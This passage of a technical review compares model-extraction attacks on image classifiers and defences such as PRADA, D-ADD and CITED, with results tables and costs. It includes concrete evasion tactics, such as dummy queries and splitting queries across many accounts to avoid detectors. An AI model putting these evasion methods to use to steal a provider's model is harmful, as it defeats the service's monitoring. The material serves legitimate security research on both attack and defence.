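To create the colour shifts, the attacker adds the same random amount to every pixel of a colour channel. This needs no gradient or surrogate, so the largest gain in the paper does not come from adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the shifts help because road-sign photographs differ greatly in contrast, and the shifted copies cover more of that variation.

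With tuned training, colour shifts gave about 24 points more agreement on road signs than JBDA's gradient step, but about 50 points less targeted transfer. On digits, colour shifts were worse on every measure. An attacker who wants a working copy of a road-sign classifier may therefore do best with colour shifts, which imitate ordinary changes in lighting, but an attacker who wants to fool the classifier needs the gradient step.

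### Why results on digits do not carry over

The same JBDA attack reached 95.1% agreement on digits and 16.9% on road signs. Handwritten digits are centred, grey and fairly alike, so 100 are enough to train a decent classifier. A road-sign classifier has to separate 43 classes despite changes in colour, lighting, distance and angle. Small gradient steps from a few photographs supply little of that variation.

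Real images gave similar or higher agreement with the target model using far fewer queries. With tuned training and no perturbed queries, 500 real digits gave 93% agreement, close to what JBDA reached with 102,400 queries. On road signs, 2,150 real photographs gave 47% agreement, while tuned training with JBDA's gradient step gave 39.6% after about 110,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues had reported much better road-sign surrogates, with 71.42% accuracy from 1,000 seeds. Part of the difference may come from how they divided the dataset, which contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign. Juuti and colleagues kept all the photographs of a sign in one set, and write that Papernot and colleagues did not. If the seeds and the test images show the same signs, the test overstates the surrogate's accuracy. But Juuti and colleagues also used fewer seeds and a stricter score, so the effect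 of the overlap is unclear.

For road signs, too, a high transfer rate can be poor evidence that the surrogate matches the victim. With five real photographs per class and no perturbed queries, the surrogate agreed with the victim only about 18% of the time, yet 91% of its adversarial examples made the victim predict a wrong class (untargeted transfer). At this perturbation size, almost any road-sign surrogate would have a high untargeted transfer rate, so that rate can't be used to compare ways of choosing queries there.

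Random images fail for the opposite reason. Juuti and colleagues re-ran an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts from random points and searches between them for the victim's decision boundary. On digits, the attack's surrogate matched the victim best on random images but agreed with it on only 6.3% of real ones.

### Perturbing images or selecting them

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is a harder test than digits. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three CIFAR-10 victims and 180 surrogates for each, using only hard labels. They compared perturbed queries with random sampling and active learning, but did not run JBDA or CloudLeak.

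The perturbed queries came from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes the surrogate switch class. In each round, the attacker sends some unmodified images and a perturbed version of each.

The active learning strategy, adapted from the ActiveThief attack, also uses DeepFool, but only to measure how large a perturbation each image would need to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. The attacker keeps the images that need the smallest perturbations, picks a varied subset of those, and sends them unmodified to the victim. Both strategies aim for inputs near the surrogate's boundary, but this one finds real images that are already close instead of moving images to it.

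In this comparison, the attacker drew queries from 45,000 images that Oliynyk and colleagues had made with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the change in the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points, relative to random sampling with the same number of queries. SimpleNet is a small network. One of the two ResNet-34 victims was also pre-trained.

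| Queries | SimpleNet, selected | SimpleNet, perturbed | ResNet-34, selected | ResNet-34, perturbed | Pre-trained ResNet-34, selected | Pre-trained ResNet-34, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.58 | −2.60 | +2.24 | −0.37 | +1.19 | −2.38 |
| 5,000 | −0.46 | −2.95 | +3.31 | +1.31 | −2.11 | −3.13 |
| 10,000 | +3.60 | −3.57 | +4.79 | +2.44 | +4.93 | −0.18 |
| 20,000 | +1.26 | −1.33 | +2.60 | −0.02 | +4.46 | +3.03 |

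Selection beat perturbation in all twelve pairs. On average, selection raised accuracy by 2.0 points and perturbation lowered it by 0.8. Individual results are less reliable, because something other than the number of queries can shift accuracy by about three points. Against the pre-trained victim, for example, plain sampling gave 71.97% with 5,000 queries but 69.01% with 20,000.

The perturbed images probably did little to improve the surrogate because few of them changed the victim's label. Transfer rates in these experiments ranged from 0% to 16%, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's perturbations were too small. The attacker therefore usually got the same label from both queries, when the second could have been used on a new image. The second label can still correct the surrogate near its decision boundary, but in most of these tests a new image helped more.

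In CloudLeak's own tests, by contrast, FeatureFool outperformed random images. The attacker sent only the perturbed versions, so perturbation did not reduce the number of different images. The attacker could also use confidence scores. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, as could the perturbation method.

### Which choices matter more

Other choices in the same experiments had much larger effects than how queries were picked. Against the SimpleNet victim, 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images gave 50.26% accuracy with an untrained SimpleNet surrogate and 82.20% with the pre-trained ResNet-18. This 32-point gap reflects differences in both architecture and pre-training. With 45,000 images, the gap was only 5 points.

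The next comparison varied the source of the images. With 1,000 queries, the same ResNet-18 reached 82.20% with CIFAR-10 images, 68.60% with images from CINIC-10 (a related but more varied set with the same ten classes), and 66.20% with the generated images.

Oliynyk and colleagues also advise attackers to match the surrogate to the complexity of their own data. A large surrogate is useful when the attacker has many varied images, but with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smaller ResNet-18 surrogate beat ResNet-34 against all three victims. CloudLeak instead recommends a complex network. Matching the surrogate to the data is practical because attackers can inspect their own data but not the victim.

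### Natural and generated images

Several later attacks do not use perturbed seeds. Knockoff Nets sends natural photographs that need not be related to the victim's task, and can use reinforcement learning to learn which kinds help the surrogate most. ActiveThief also starts from unrelated public images but selects them by active learning. MAZE and data-free model extraction need no existing images. They train a generator to make queries for which the surrogate's and victim's outputs differ.

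Searching for inputs on which the victim and surrogate disagree is better in one respect than searching near the surrogate's boundary, because every disagreement reveals an error in the copy. But finding disagreements takes many queries. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the victim's scores change with the input. Without access to the victim's gradient, they have to estimate it by querying many slightly different inputs.

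Oliynyk and colleagues collected published results on CIFAR-10. The table includes a 2018 attack by Pengcheng, Yi and Zhang, which combines active learning with perturbed queries and is the most similar to JBDA in the collection. It also includes the attack from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, which trains the surrogate partly on unlabeled images. Accuracy and agreement are in percent, and a dash marks a figure missing from the collection.

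| Attack | Images sent | Queries | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengcheng, Yi and Zhang | Perturbed and plain, from the victim's kind of data | 1,600 | over 91 | – | 77.47 |
| | | 25,600 | over 91 | – | 84.12 |
| *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction* (scores) | Real, from the victim's kind of data | 1,000 | 95.75 | 90.63 | 91.39 |
| ActiveThief (hard labels) | Selected public images | 10,000 | – | – | 64.23 |
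| | | 120,000 | – | – | 84.99 |
| ActiveThief (scores) | Selected public images | 10,000 | – | – | 77.29 |
| MAZE (scores) | Generated | 30 million | 92.26 | 89.85 | – |
| Data-free model extraction (scores) | Generated | 20 million | 95.50 | 88.10 | – |
| Oliynyk and colleagues (hard labels) | Generated, then selected | 10,000 | 93.61 | 78.51 | 78.55 |

The victims and surrogates differ from row to row, so only the large gaps are informative. An attacker with suitable real images and a good way to use unlabelled ones did better with 1,000 queries than the perturbed-query attack did with 25,600. ActiveThief needed about 120,000 unrelated images to match that attack, so perturbing suitable images can save many queries compared with sending unrelated ones.

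Attacks that use a generator come close to the victim's accuracy without real images, but they need tens of millions of queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of falling in the region that matters to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that rate, 20 million random images would contain about two useful ones, so the generator has to be trained to produce images in that region.

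Oliynyk and colleagues are generous in calling their attack data-free, since both Stable Diffusion and the pre-trained surrogate learned from real pictures. They are also generous in calling it comparable to attacks with millions of queries. Two generator attacks that also use only hard labels reached 84.51% and 87.93% with eight million queries each, 6 to 9 points higher than their attack. Their result is still striking for 10,000 queries, and it suggests that an attacker today can make up for a missing dataset more efficiently with a public image generator than with gradient steps from a few seeds.

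### What the victim adds beyond labels

An attacker who already has suitable images may hardly need the victim model. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tests this with an attacker whose only queries are a random subset of the victim's training images. On CIFAR-10, where the victim was 95.54% accurate, the surrogate reached 79.21% with a tenth of the images and 92.09% with half.

The researchers then trained the same surrogate three times, using the victim's scores, its hard labels and the true labels from the dataset. The results were nearly the same, and the surrogate learned no faster from the victim than from the true labels. They conclude that the victim serves as a labelling service, and that other ways of getting labels are sometimes cheaper.

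This is a serious objection to claims of theft, but the test favours it by using the victim's own training images. A network usually classifies those almost perfectly, with scores close to 1 for the right class, so the victim's answers gave the surrogate little to learn beyond the true labels. Photographs outside the training set would have been a better test, because the victim's answers would have reflected its mistakes and uncertainty.

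*Beyond Labeling Oracles* puts the cost of having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at $2,000 to $2,400. Data-free extraction with 20 million queries costs less than the higher figure only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Amazon's old price of a dollar per 10,000 predictions was just under that limit, but at Microsoft's price in the CloudLeak road-sign test, a dollar per 1,000, the queries would cost $20,000. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images saves money at any price below 80 cents per query. Perturbed-query attacks of CloudLeak's size are therefore affordable, but so is paying people to label the same few thousand images, unless the task needs experts, as labeling medical images does.

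### Agreement and the victim's mistakes

High agreement seems to answer the sceptics, since it compares the surrogate with the victim and not with the truth. Oliynyk and colleagues' results show why it often doesn't. They split the test images by whether the victim was right. If $A$ is the victim's accuracy, $F$ the agreement and $B$ the share of images that both models classify correctly, the share of the victim's mistakes that the surrogate repeats is

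$$\frac{F - B}{1 - A}.$$

After 45,000 queries with real CIFAR-10 images, the surrogates repeated 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. The surrogate that repeated 21% of mistakes was about three points more accurate than its victim (96.67% against 93.61%) and agreed with it on 93.50% of images. A perfect classifier that had never queried the victim would have agreed with it on 93.61%.

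Such a surrogate has learned the task but very little about this particular victim. It would save someone from paying the victim's fee but would be much less useful for studying the victim's errors. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* attributes the limit on agreement between surrogate and victim to randomness in training, and Oliynyk and colleagues add that this randomness mostly affects how the surrogate handles inputs the victim gets wrong.

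They conclude that the victim's accuracy sets a ceiling on agreement, so better victims are easier to copy. This generally holds in their data, but agreement can exceed the victim's accuracy. One ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with the SimpleNet victim on 91.95% of images, while that victim's accuracy was 91.76%.

The victim's answers matter more for transfer. Juuti and colleagues found that, with 50 real digits per class, replacing hard labels with scores raised ordinary transfer from 48% to 65%. Across their digit and road-sign tests, the same change raised agreement by at most three points. A study of text classifiers by He and colleagues found the same pattern. Scores evidently give the surrogate information about the victim's boundary that a human labeller could not supply, and this information has little effect on accuracy.

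### When images or queries are scarce

Extra queries did help when the attacker had little of the victim's training data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, adding queries from other sources improved the attacker's result by up to 50% when they had 1% of the victim's training images, but by at most 1.4% when they had half.

JBDA was designed for the first situation. With tuned training, supplementing the real seeds with copies perturbed towards random classes increased targeted transfer about sixfold on digits and fivefold on road signs, and raised agreement by about 15 points on both. An attacker who has ten images per class, no access to more and a large query budget gains a great deal from perturbing them, especially if the aim is to fool the victim.

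A small query budget is a weaker reason to perturb queries. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, perturbation lowered accuracy in five cases out of six. They think a surrogate trained on so few labels is too poor to guide the choice of images, a problem that affects any method relying on the surrogate's gradient. CloudLeak's results are the main evidence that perturbation helps with few queries, and its pre-trained surrogates may have been good enough to avoid this problem.

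Queries far from ordinary images also depend on the victim answering them consistently. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested victims that gave plausible but false answers whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Extra queries then helped less, and some attackers did worse than if they had sent only their own real images. CloudLeak aims for such low-confidence inputs, so a victim like this would answer many of its queries falsely.

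### How researchers compare attacks

Theory cannot yet quantify the limits of extraction, according to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, so the choice between these methods rests on experiments. Most published experiments are hard to compare. In the framework for comparing attacks, Oliynyk sorts 47 papers on image classifiers by what the attacker knows: the kind of data available, the form of the victim's answers, and whether the surrogate shares the victim's architecture. Of the 24 resulting combinations, the most popular contains 11 papers and a quarter contain none.

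Under this framework, only attacks within the same combination are directly comparable. The published results of JBDA and CloudLeak are therefore not comparable, because JBDA used hard labels and the framework lists CloudLeak as using scores. The framework also treats a pre-trained surrogate as an advantage that papers should report, but many do not say whether they used one. MNIST appears in 21 of the 47 papers, second to CIFAR-10 with 38.

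Transfer rates are the least comparable of all. Twelve of the papers report them, with maximum perturbations ranging from 0.01 to 0.90. The attack method also affects the rate. Juuti and colleagues tested three methods on their digit victims, using the same JBDA surrogates and perturbation limit. Plain FGSM fooled the victim 24.4% of the time, a version with momentum 40.6%, and a simple repeated version 57.4%. The FGSM figure is close to the 22.35% that Papernot and colleagues measured on their own digit classifier at nearly the same perturbation size, so a later paper that reports 57% may have improved only the final step.

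An attacker faces a similar problem in judging a surrogate, since they may have no images like the victim's to test it on. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a surrogate on 1,000 generated images, it was 93.18% accurate on other generated images but 66.20% accurate on real ones. With CINIC-10, testing on the attacker's images instead underestimated the surrogate's accuracy, giving 61.22% when it scored 68.60% on the victim's task.

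## Experiments on detecting and resisting the queries

In most of the laboratory comparisons, the victim model answered every query the same way, whoever sent it. A provider can instead check a customer's queries for signs of extraction, or alter the answers that would help an attacker most.

JBDA's queries are easy to recognise because the attacker makes each new one by taking a step of fixed size from an earlier one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each of a digit's 784 pixels changes by 0.1, so the straight-line distance between the two images is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, or slightly less if clipping stops some pixels from changing. Two separately written digits are 7 apart if they differ completely in just 49 pixels. A provider who measures the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one will therefore see many values at or just below 2.8.

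### How PRADA works

The PRADA detector, by Juuti and colleagues, looks for such clusters of distances. It relies on a mathematical result that the distance between two random points in a box almost follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve. Juuti and colleagues expected honest customers' queries to produce a similar curve and an attacker's queries to distort it. For each customer, PRADA does the following:

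1. It takes the victim's label for the new query and measures the distance to every stored query with the same label.
2. It records the smallest of these distances. (The first query in each class has nothing to compare with, so it is only stored.)
3. It stores the query if that distance is above a threshold for the class, which is the average smallest distance among the stored queries minus one standard deviation. This keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
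4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution.

Step 4 uses the Shapiro-Wilk test. If $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance and $\bar x$ the average, the test computes

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

where the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for a bell-shaped set of distances. If half the distances were exactly 2.8 and half exactly 7, it would be about 0.64. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$ that the provider chooses.

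The mathematical result concerns the distance between two random points, but PRADA uses the distance to the nearest of many points, which may not have the same distribution. Each service would therefore need to check on its own traffic whether honest customers' distances form a bell curve.

### Detection and false alarms

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on JBDA, on their own two attacks (one steps towards random classes, the other shifts colours), and on the line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives the number of queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

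| Victim and threshold | False alarms | JBDA | Steps towards random classes | Colour shifts | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 | – | 5,560 |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | – | 5,560 |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

PRADA usually detected an attack soon after the attacker stopped sending real images (100 for digits and 430 for road signs). The line search attack went undetected for longer because its first 5,000 queries were random.

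An alarm at that point comes too late to prevent much of the copying, because with tuned training the real digits alone were enough to produce a surrogate that agreed closely with the victim. That surrogate's targeted adversarial examples seldom transferred, so blocking the account would do more to stop adversarial examples than to stop copying.

To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated honest customers who each sent 6,000 images. They divided these into 120 chunks of 50 and counted the chunks with at least one alarm. A rate of 0.6% therefore means about 0.7 false alarms per customer. They also simulated a self-driving car that photographs each road sign 30 times as it approaches. These honest queries are close together, and they set off many false alarms at the 0.94 threshold. The 0.1% rate in the table excludes these queries. PRADA missed the steps towards random classes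 at every lower threshold, so a provider with customers like this would have to choose between false alarms and missed attacks.

PRADA also has to keep many of its customers' images, which took between 1 and 30 megabytes for each customer who sent 6,000 queries.

### How an attacker can avoid the alarm

Queries made by stepping towards random classes escaped detection because the steps were large, about a quarter of each pixel's range. On road signs, steps of this size happened to produce distances between queries similar to those between real photographs. An attacker can choose the step size to avoid detection, although Juuti and colleagues warn that it may not be the best size for training the surrogate.

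The attacker can also send dummy queries to fill in the missing parts of the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 JBDA queries on digits would take at least 14,274 dummy queries. These would cost about $14 at the price in CloudLeak's road-sign test, $1 per 1,000 queries, so a quota would be a greater obstacle than the price.

The estimate assumes that the attacker can produce images at exactly the right distances. When Juuti and colleagues tried adding random noise to real images, the distribution of distances had two separate peaks, and PRADA still detected the attack. They also tried checking each noisy image against the detector before sending it. This worked at first, but after about 50 images they had to generate thousands of candidates to find one that passed.

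### CloudLeak's test of PRADA

CloudLeak's queries should be harder to detect than JBDA's, because they are made from new images in each round and usually differ from one another by more than a small step.

Yu and colleagues report 30 runs of PRADA against perturbed queries for their road-sign and flower classifiers. PRADA missed six runs and flagged the other 24 after 110 to 350 queries. It needs more than 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, so 110 queries is close to the earliest possible detection.

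Yu and colleagues conclude that their attacks "can easily evade" PRADA, but the provider could have ended the flagged runs early by blocking the account. Their attacks on these two classifiers used budgets of 430 to 2,550 queries, and attacks with the smallest budget produced only poor surrogates.

The 24 detections are also weaker evidence for PRADA than they seem. The reported runs all used higher thresholds than the ones Yu and colleagues had calculated to give no false alarms for each classifier. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of alarms, so PRADA would have missed at least the same six runs at the calculated thresholds. Raising the threshold further caught every run, but Yu and colleagues report false positives of up to 93%. At that rate, PRADA would flag most attackers even if it couldn't distinguish them from honest customers. Yu and colleagues report no run with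 unperturbed photographs sent in the same way, so it is unclear whether the perturbations or the photographs themselves triggered the alarms.

### A detector for individual queries

Yu and colleagues propose their own detector, DefenseNet, which judges each query separately. They train a network, collect its hidden-layer outputs for each image, and model how these features are distributed. A support vector machine then separates ordinary images from adversarial ones. This is a reasonable way to detect FeatureFool, which moves an image's features towards those of another class.

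The reported detection rate is as high as 91%, but the false-alarm rate is not reported. That rate matters because attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest queries, about 50 of every 51 queries it flags will be honest.

Yu and colleagues also did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. FeatureFool already minimises a sum of penalties, so the attacker could train a similar detector and add its output as another penalty. It is unknown whether the resulting images would still make good queries.

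### Noise near the boundary

A provider who cannot identify attackers can make some answers less useful to everyone. The boundary differentially private layer of Zheng and others (2019) randomly changes the victim model's answers to inputs near its decision boundary. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much an answer can reveal, which here means how well an attacker can tell which side of the boundary an input is on.

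*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes the layer for a victim with two classes. Within a set distance of the boundary, the layer flips the label with probability

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\epsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\epsilon}},$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise. The original tests used $\epsilon = 0.01$, for which the formula gives about 0.46, although the paper states 0.48. Either way, an answer near the boundary is little better than a coin toss.

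An attacker who can repeat a query could average out the noise. With a flip probability of 0.46, the majority of about 800 answers would be right roughly 98% of the time. The provider can prevent this by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the query is repeated. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that without such storage the layer fails against a later extraction attack. It also notes that a deep network's boundary has no simple formula, so it is hard to tell which inputs are close to the boundary.

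The layer harms honest users most on borderline inputs. Suppose 10% of their inputs fall in the noisy zone, where the victim model is normally right 70% of the time. The noise lowers that to about 51%. Overall accuracy drops by less than two points, but the answers become nearly useless for the inputs where users most need help.

By comparison, a surrogate loses little, since it would still agree with the victim on 95% of these inputs if it matched the victim everywhere outside the zone and guessed inside it. This may be why the tests by Zheng and others still showed an extraction rate close to 90% with many queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), which proposes a rival defence, reports that figure.

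The layer also works only if the attacker's queries are close to the victim's boundary. Some perturbations fail to transfer, as in the earlier four-input example. If such a perturbation also leaves the input outside the noisy zone, the attacker receives a clean label for an input the surrogate gets wrong.

### Changing the scores but not the label

Another group of defences alters the victim's scores without changing which class scores highest. If the victim scores the photograph of a stop sign 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, the service might return 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. Honest users still get the same label, but they can no longer rely on the scores, for example to decide when a person should check the answer.

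Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *D-ADD* that an attacker can undo this kind of defence by keeping only the top class, which JBDA already does and CloudLeak can do. They conclude that such defences offer almost no protection against hard-label attacks.

That is fair for accuracy but less so for transfer, which fell in both the BERT and digit experiments when the attacker had only hard labels. Altering the scores may therefore make the victim somewhat harder to fool, even when it does not prevent copying.

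### Attacks that use ordinary images

PRADA has little to detect when an attacker sends unrelated photographs instead of perturbed copies. Mei and colleagues tested it against Knockoff Nets, an attack of this kind, using victim models trained on five datasets. The queries came from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured how often PRADA ranks malicious queries as more suspicious than honest ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. The results were 63% for MNIST, 50% for clothing images and 42% for CIFAR-10, but 86% for CIFAR-100 and 98% for flowers.

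PRADA was therefore weak for three of the five victims and good for one. Mei and colleagues also say that PRADA works against JBDA and is unsuitable against attacks that use generated images, but they did not test either claim. The evidence that it works against JBDA comes from Juuti and colleagues.

PRADA detects queries made from other queries, but extraction does not require making them that way. An attacker who wants a working copy of the model can avoid PRADA by using selected real images, which usually work better anyway. PRADA most easily catches attackers who have only a few images and want to fool the victim model, because they have the most reason to perturb images.

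Mei and colleagues' own defence, D-ADD, checks whether an account's queries resemble the victim's training data. It keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account, takes their features from inside the victim, and groups them by predicted class. If $n_c$ of the $N$ stored queries are in class $c$, the account's score is

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\Big(\|\mu_c - m_c\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_c + S_c - 2(\Sigma_c S_c)^{1/2}\big]\Big).$$

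Here $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the average and covariance (the spread and correlations) of the training images' features in that class, and $m_c$ and $S_c$ are the same quantities for the queries. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, D-ADD reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 87.11% to 12.42%, close to random guessing. Against an attack with generated images and hard labels, it reduced accuracy from 89.01% to 10.24%. The victims lost at most 0.37 points of accuracy on their own test images, but the loss may be larger for customers whose images come from a slightly different source. At a threshold that accepted 95% of such honest queries, D-ADD accepted only 2% to 6% of the malicious ones. The other 5% of honest queries would receive random labels.

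D-ADD assumes that attackers lack images like the victim's training images. Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images with a much larger number of other images. The resulting surrogate was 27.46% accurate, while one trained on the 5,000 real images alone reached 70.48%. An attacker with suitable images would therefore do better to send only those.

CloudLeak's attackers had suitable images, as did JBDA's in their seeds. Mei and colleagues did not test either attack, so it is unclear whether the perturbations would move the features far enough for D-ADD to detect the change.

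### Spreading queries over many accounts

PRADA and D-ADD examine one account at a time. PRADA never runs its test on an account with 100 queries or fewer, so an attacker could avoid the test by splitting CloudLeak's 2,150 road-sign queries across 22 accounts.

A JBDA attacker can also remove the trace itself. Over six rounds, each of the 100 seeds grows into a family of 64 related images. If the attacker opens 64 accounts and sends one member of every family from each, no account submits two images from the same family. Lowering PRADA's minimum number of queries would not help, because the small distances occur only between images sent from different accounts.

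Mei and colleagues argue that D-ADD is harder to evade because its window is so short that an attacker would need thousands of accounts, an estimate based on attacks with millions of queries. CloudLeak's road-sign attack would need 215 accounts at ten queries each, but they did not test how many queries a new account can send before D-ADD reacts.

A provider could compare queries across all accounts, but different customers may send similar images for legitimate reasons, and the number of comparisons would grow quickly. Limiting how many accounts one person can open is a simpler way to hinder an attacker. A detector that checks each query separately, like the one Yu and colleagues propose, doesn't need to compare queries.

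### Proving ownership after the theft

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify a copied model after an attack. The method applies to graph neural networks, which classify items connected in a network, such as papers that cite one another. The owner selects items close to the victim's decision boundary and keeps the victim's answers for them as a *signature*. If a suspect model gives enough of the same answers, the owner concludes that it is a copy. The method doesn't change the service's answers, so honest users are unaffected.

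The first step in choosing the items is to compute a score meant to combine the gap between the top two classes with the overall uncertainty. As printed, the formula subtracts the larger class score from the smaller and replaces negative results with zero, so only the uncertainty affects the score.

Shen and colleagues assume that thieves tend to query near the boundary and so carry the signature over into their copies, while honest users mostly send inputs that the victim model classifies with high confidence. They say their experiments support this, but they do not compare queries near the boundary with others. The signatures did help separate 15 extracted models from 15 independently trained ones. On a citation network, CITED scored 59.29 out of 100 on a measure of how well a method both recognises copies and clears independent models, compared with at most 20.53 for three watermarking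 methods. The description of the extraction attack does not mention choosing queries near the boundary, so signatures may also survive ordinary queries.

They are less certain to survive JBDA or CloudLeak, whose queries may be far from the victim's boundary. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests, image surrogates repeated at most about half of the victim's mistakes, which suggests that a surrogate can differ from the victim most where the victim's confidence is low. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, but an attacker who uses a surrogate only to make adversarial examples never has to give anyone access to it.
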